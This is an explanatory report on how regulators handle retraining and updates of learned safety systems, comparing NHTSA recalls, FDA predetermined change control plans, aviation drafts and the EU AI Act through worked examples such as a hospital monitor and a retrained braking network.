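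Drivers notice at once when a car brakes for nothing. If the update had instead made the emergency braking act too late, they would have found out only when they needed it. Customer reports are therefore better at revealing nuisance activations than late ones. The quick response also left some cars without automatic emergency braking until the correction arrived.

Tesla declared a recall on 26 October. Every affected car had the corrected software by 12 November, and no owner had to visit a workshop. According to a statement quoted by InsideEVs, NHTSA requires a recall notice whenever a manufacturer uses an over-the-air update to correct a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. The notice can follow the correction, as it did here.

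### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a manufacturer to submit a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a network that improves with each new batch of data, this could mean an application for every retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

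The agency explains what such a plan should contain in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers do need the agency's authorisation for the plan itself. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects from each.
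- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the criteria for passing, fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or other sites. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will prevent repeated use of the same test set from gradually influencing development. The same problem arises with ACAS X's simulated encounters.

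Manufacturers should compare each new version of a device with both the original and the version before it. Suppose a plan lets an update lower a monitor's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, by up to 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before it, five updates could lower the sensitivity from 95 to 85 percent. Comparing each version with the original as well would keep the sensitivity at 93 percent or higher.

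One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original. Whether it passes depends on the size of the test as well as the score. With an original sensitivity of 90 percent and a margin of 3 points, the test has to rule out anything below 87 percent. A simple estimate of the lowest plausible sensitivity is

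lowest plausible value = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the measured sensitivity and n the number of emergencies in the test. A retrained monitor that detects 90 of 100 emergencies could plausibly have a sensitivity of only 85.1 percent, so it fails. If it detects 900 of 1,000, the bound is 88.4 percent and it passes.

The next table gives some of the FDA's other examples, all hypothetical, of what a manufacturer with an authorised plan can and cannot do.

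| Device | Can go ahead under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor | Retrain to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity within the margin | Claim that the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins |
| Ventilator advice | Retrain for a group of patients named in the plan | Do the same retraining, but judge the results against a different reference standard |
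| Feeding-tube check on X-rays | Retrain to find more misplaced tubes | Add detection of a collapsed lung |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Retrain to detect abnormalities more accurately | Claim better results in a group of children the plan did not cover |

The FDA treats the changes in both examples as outside the authorisation. The monitor that learned to predict instability kept the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, but it needs a new application because the manufacturer wants to sell it for a new purpose and the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In the ventilator example, the plan included the change, but the manufacturer could not follow the agreed protocol.

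JET's predictor gave more late alarms after it was retrained. A retrained hospital monitor could do the same and still meet both of the FDA's example criteria, unless the manufacturer also set a limit on alarm delay.

The guidance covers functions that the manufacturer did not mean to change. Manufacturers should assess how each modification affects the device's other software and its hardware. The FDA also asks how they will check critical safety features, such as alarms, after an update, and whether they have criteria for a rollback. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. Releasing a significant change outside the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA may seek a seizure or an injunction.

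### Frozen models and models that learn in service

In all the examples in the table, the manufacturer retrains a model and tests the new version before releasing it. Between releases the model is frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change as it processes new data.

Some models keep learning during use, which changes their parameters. If 1,000 hospital monitors each learned from their own patients and updated once a week, they would produce 52,000 versions a year. Nobody could run a full clinical test on each version, and a fault in one hospital might not appear in another.

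A manufacturer can instead validate a range of versions in advance. Suppose a monitor may adjust only its alarm threshold, and only between 0.4 and 0.6. The manufacturer can test the two ends and many values between them, then block any adjustment outside the range. This works for one number, but a network with thousands of changing parameters has far too many combinations to test.

The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set such boundaries. It also wants to know whether an update will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients. Freezing a model makes it easier to test but does not keep it accurate, as JET's original predictor showed.

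### The aviation proposals

Aviation authorities have mostly started with frozen models. The FAA's July 2024 roadmap for assuring the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The roadmap sets out principles and planned work but creates no requirements for manufacturers. As of December 2026, the FAA does not appear to have issued a general rule for either kind.

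Europe is closer to having rules. EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it contains general specifications with guidance on how to meet them. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA does not appear to have adopted the specifications by December 2026.

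The rulemaking builds on guidance that EASA wrote for AI that assists people or works with them. In that guidance, EASA assumed that training had finished before approval. EASA has also consulted on an expanded version that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. In a 2026 paper, EASA described the most autonomous category as one in which people have little or no chance to intervene in real time.

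The most detailed process for developing learned systems is a draft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, from a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue is limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and to models that stay frozen in use. Reinforcement learning, which produced some of the X-62A's controllers, is left for a second issue.

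The committee also excluded the most critical functions. Aviation engineers assign each function an assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E. The draft covers only functions at level C and below, and level C corresponds to failures rated "major". This limits the damage a learned function could do if its rating is right. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", so the standard could have covered a learned function with the same mistaken rating.

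The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. After publication, manufacturers would still need regulators to accept the standard as a way of meeting their rules.

The committee treats a deployed model as software that either qualifies or does not. A retrained model is therefore a new version and has to qualify again, though engineers could presumably reuse any evidence unaffected by the retraining. The presentation does not describe an equivalent of the FDA's plan, under which a manufacturer gets permission in advance for later versions.

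Approval may also come with checks after a system enters service. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, described a traffic detection system that the agency might certify early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once it is in use.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to first show that their systems meets its requirements, in a process called conformity assessment. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market. Under Article 43, it must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", but the Act allows for changes planned in advance.

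Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning in service are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

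The exemption in Article 43 mentions only systems that keep learning. But the definition in Article 3 excludes planned changes to any system, and this wording suggests that scheduled retraining of a frozen model should be exempt too.

The AI Act's plans for updates resemble the FDA's, but often get less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews every plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the Act, providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so a company can write its own plan and judge it sufficient, though authorities can challenge that judgement later.

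These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. They were originally due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, but the EU postponed both dates in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month.

Cars and aircraft have their own approval systems, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. EU regulators must instead take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write rules for those sectors.

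### One retrained braking network under four regimes

Suppose a car has a learned network for ordinary braking and a separate emergency function. The emergency function works above 8 m/s and brakes hard when the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds. The old network slows for stopped traffic at 2 m/s². Engineers retrain it with a score that rewards shorter journeys, and it learns to brake later and harder, at 5 m/s². Its average score improves, and it still stops in time.

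For a car that is braking steadily to stop exactly at the queue, the gap is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration. Therefore

time to collision = gap ÷ speed = v ÷ (2a)

With the old network, the time to collision is still 2 seconds when the car slows to 8 m/s, the speed at which the emergency function switches off. With the new network, the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds while the car is still moving at 15 m/s. The unchanged emergency function therefore interrupts every stop that begins above 15 m/s, and a following driver may not react in time.

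The table applies each regime's rules to this change, assuming the network is a product that regime covers. No regulator has ruled on such a case. Entries marked "inferred" extend the general rules to this change.

| Regime | Who decides that the change is small? | Must engineers re-test the emergency function? | What evidence is due? | What triggers withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US road-safety law | The manufacturer | No specific duty to repeat the tests after an update (inferred) | None to NHTSA before release (inferred); a report if there is a safety defect | A defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk |
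| FDA change plan | The manufacturer, within limits the FDA has authorised | Yes, if it follows the guidance on other functions (inferred) | Results that meet the agreed criteria, kept on record | Failure to meet the plan's rollback criteria, or FDA action over an unauthorised change |
| Aviation drafts | The manufacturer and the regulator, under existing rules for design changes (inferred) | Probably, because the safety assessment covers the whole system (inferred) | Evidence that the new version qualifies (inferred) | An unsafe condition, under existing rules |
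| EU AI Act | The provider at first, though authorities can disagree | Yes, if the change could affect compliance (inferred) | Documentation of a planned change, or a new conformity assessment | Failure to comply, or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |

In practice, a carmaker in Europe would follow the EU's vehicle approval rules. The aviation entries also depend on the changed product rule, under which Boeing's angle-of-attack sensors were not reviewed because they had not changed.

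The higher average score does not determine whether the update is acceptable under any of the four. It could still mislead a manufacturer whose plan tests only that score, because the retrained network would pass. To catch the problem, someone has to include the rate of emergency activations among the criteria before the retraining, or notice the possible interaction in the impact assessment. The FDA's guidance asks for this most explicitly, but it cannot ensure that the manufacturer thinks of the right interaction.

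### Should regulators agree to changes in advance?

The FDA argues that software improves through repeated revision, and that a plan lets manufacturers make those improvements without a separate application for each one. Patients also benefit sooner when a revision corrects a known fault.

Suppose a retrained monitor would detect ten more emergencies a month across all hospitals, and a separate review would take three months. Waiting for the review means 30 more missed emergencies. If there is a chance p that the review would find a hidden fault that would otherwise cause 200 missed emergencies, the delay is worthwhile only when

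p × 200 > 30, so p must exceed 15 percent

The figures are invented, and the 200 matters most. Tesla's customers exposed false braking within a day, which kept the harm small. A fault that delays alarms could go unnoticed for months, so the case for a review is stronger there.

In *Indeterminate Change*, on the FDA Law Blog, lawyers say they think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious. They criticise a separate draft, covering all medical devices, in which the agency ruled out a plan for a change involving heart-rhythm alarms in hospitals. They did not think the change added a new risk.

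The main argument against such plans is that nobody can list unforeseen interactions in advance. In a 2020 article that the FDA cites, Gerke and colleagues urged regulators to assess medical AI as part of a wider system that includes the people who use it. JATR goes further and recommends treating an entire modified aircraft as affected by default.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different kinds of retraining. If engineers add examples of a known fault and keep the same inputs and objective, a plan can specify most of the important tests, including tests of how early the alarms come and how often other protections act. A new objective can make a controller behave in ways that nobody considered when writing the plan. The braking network's new score changed its objective, so it would be better to review that change separately, with the emergency function running.
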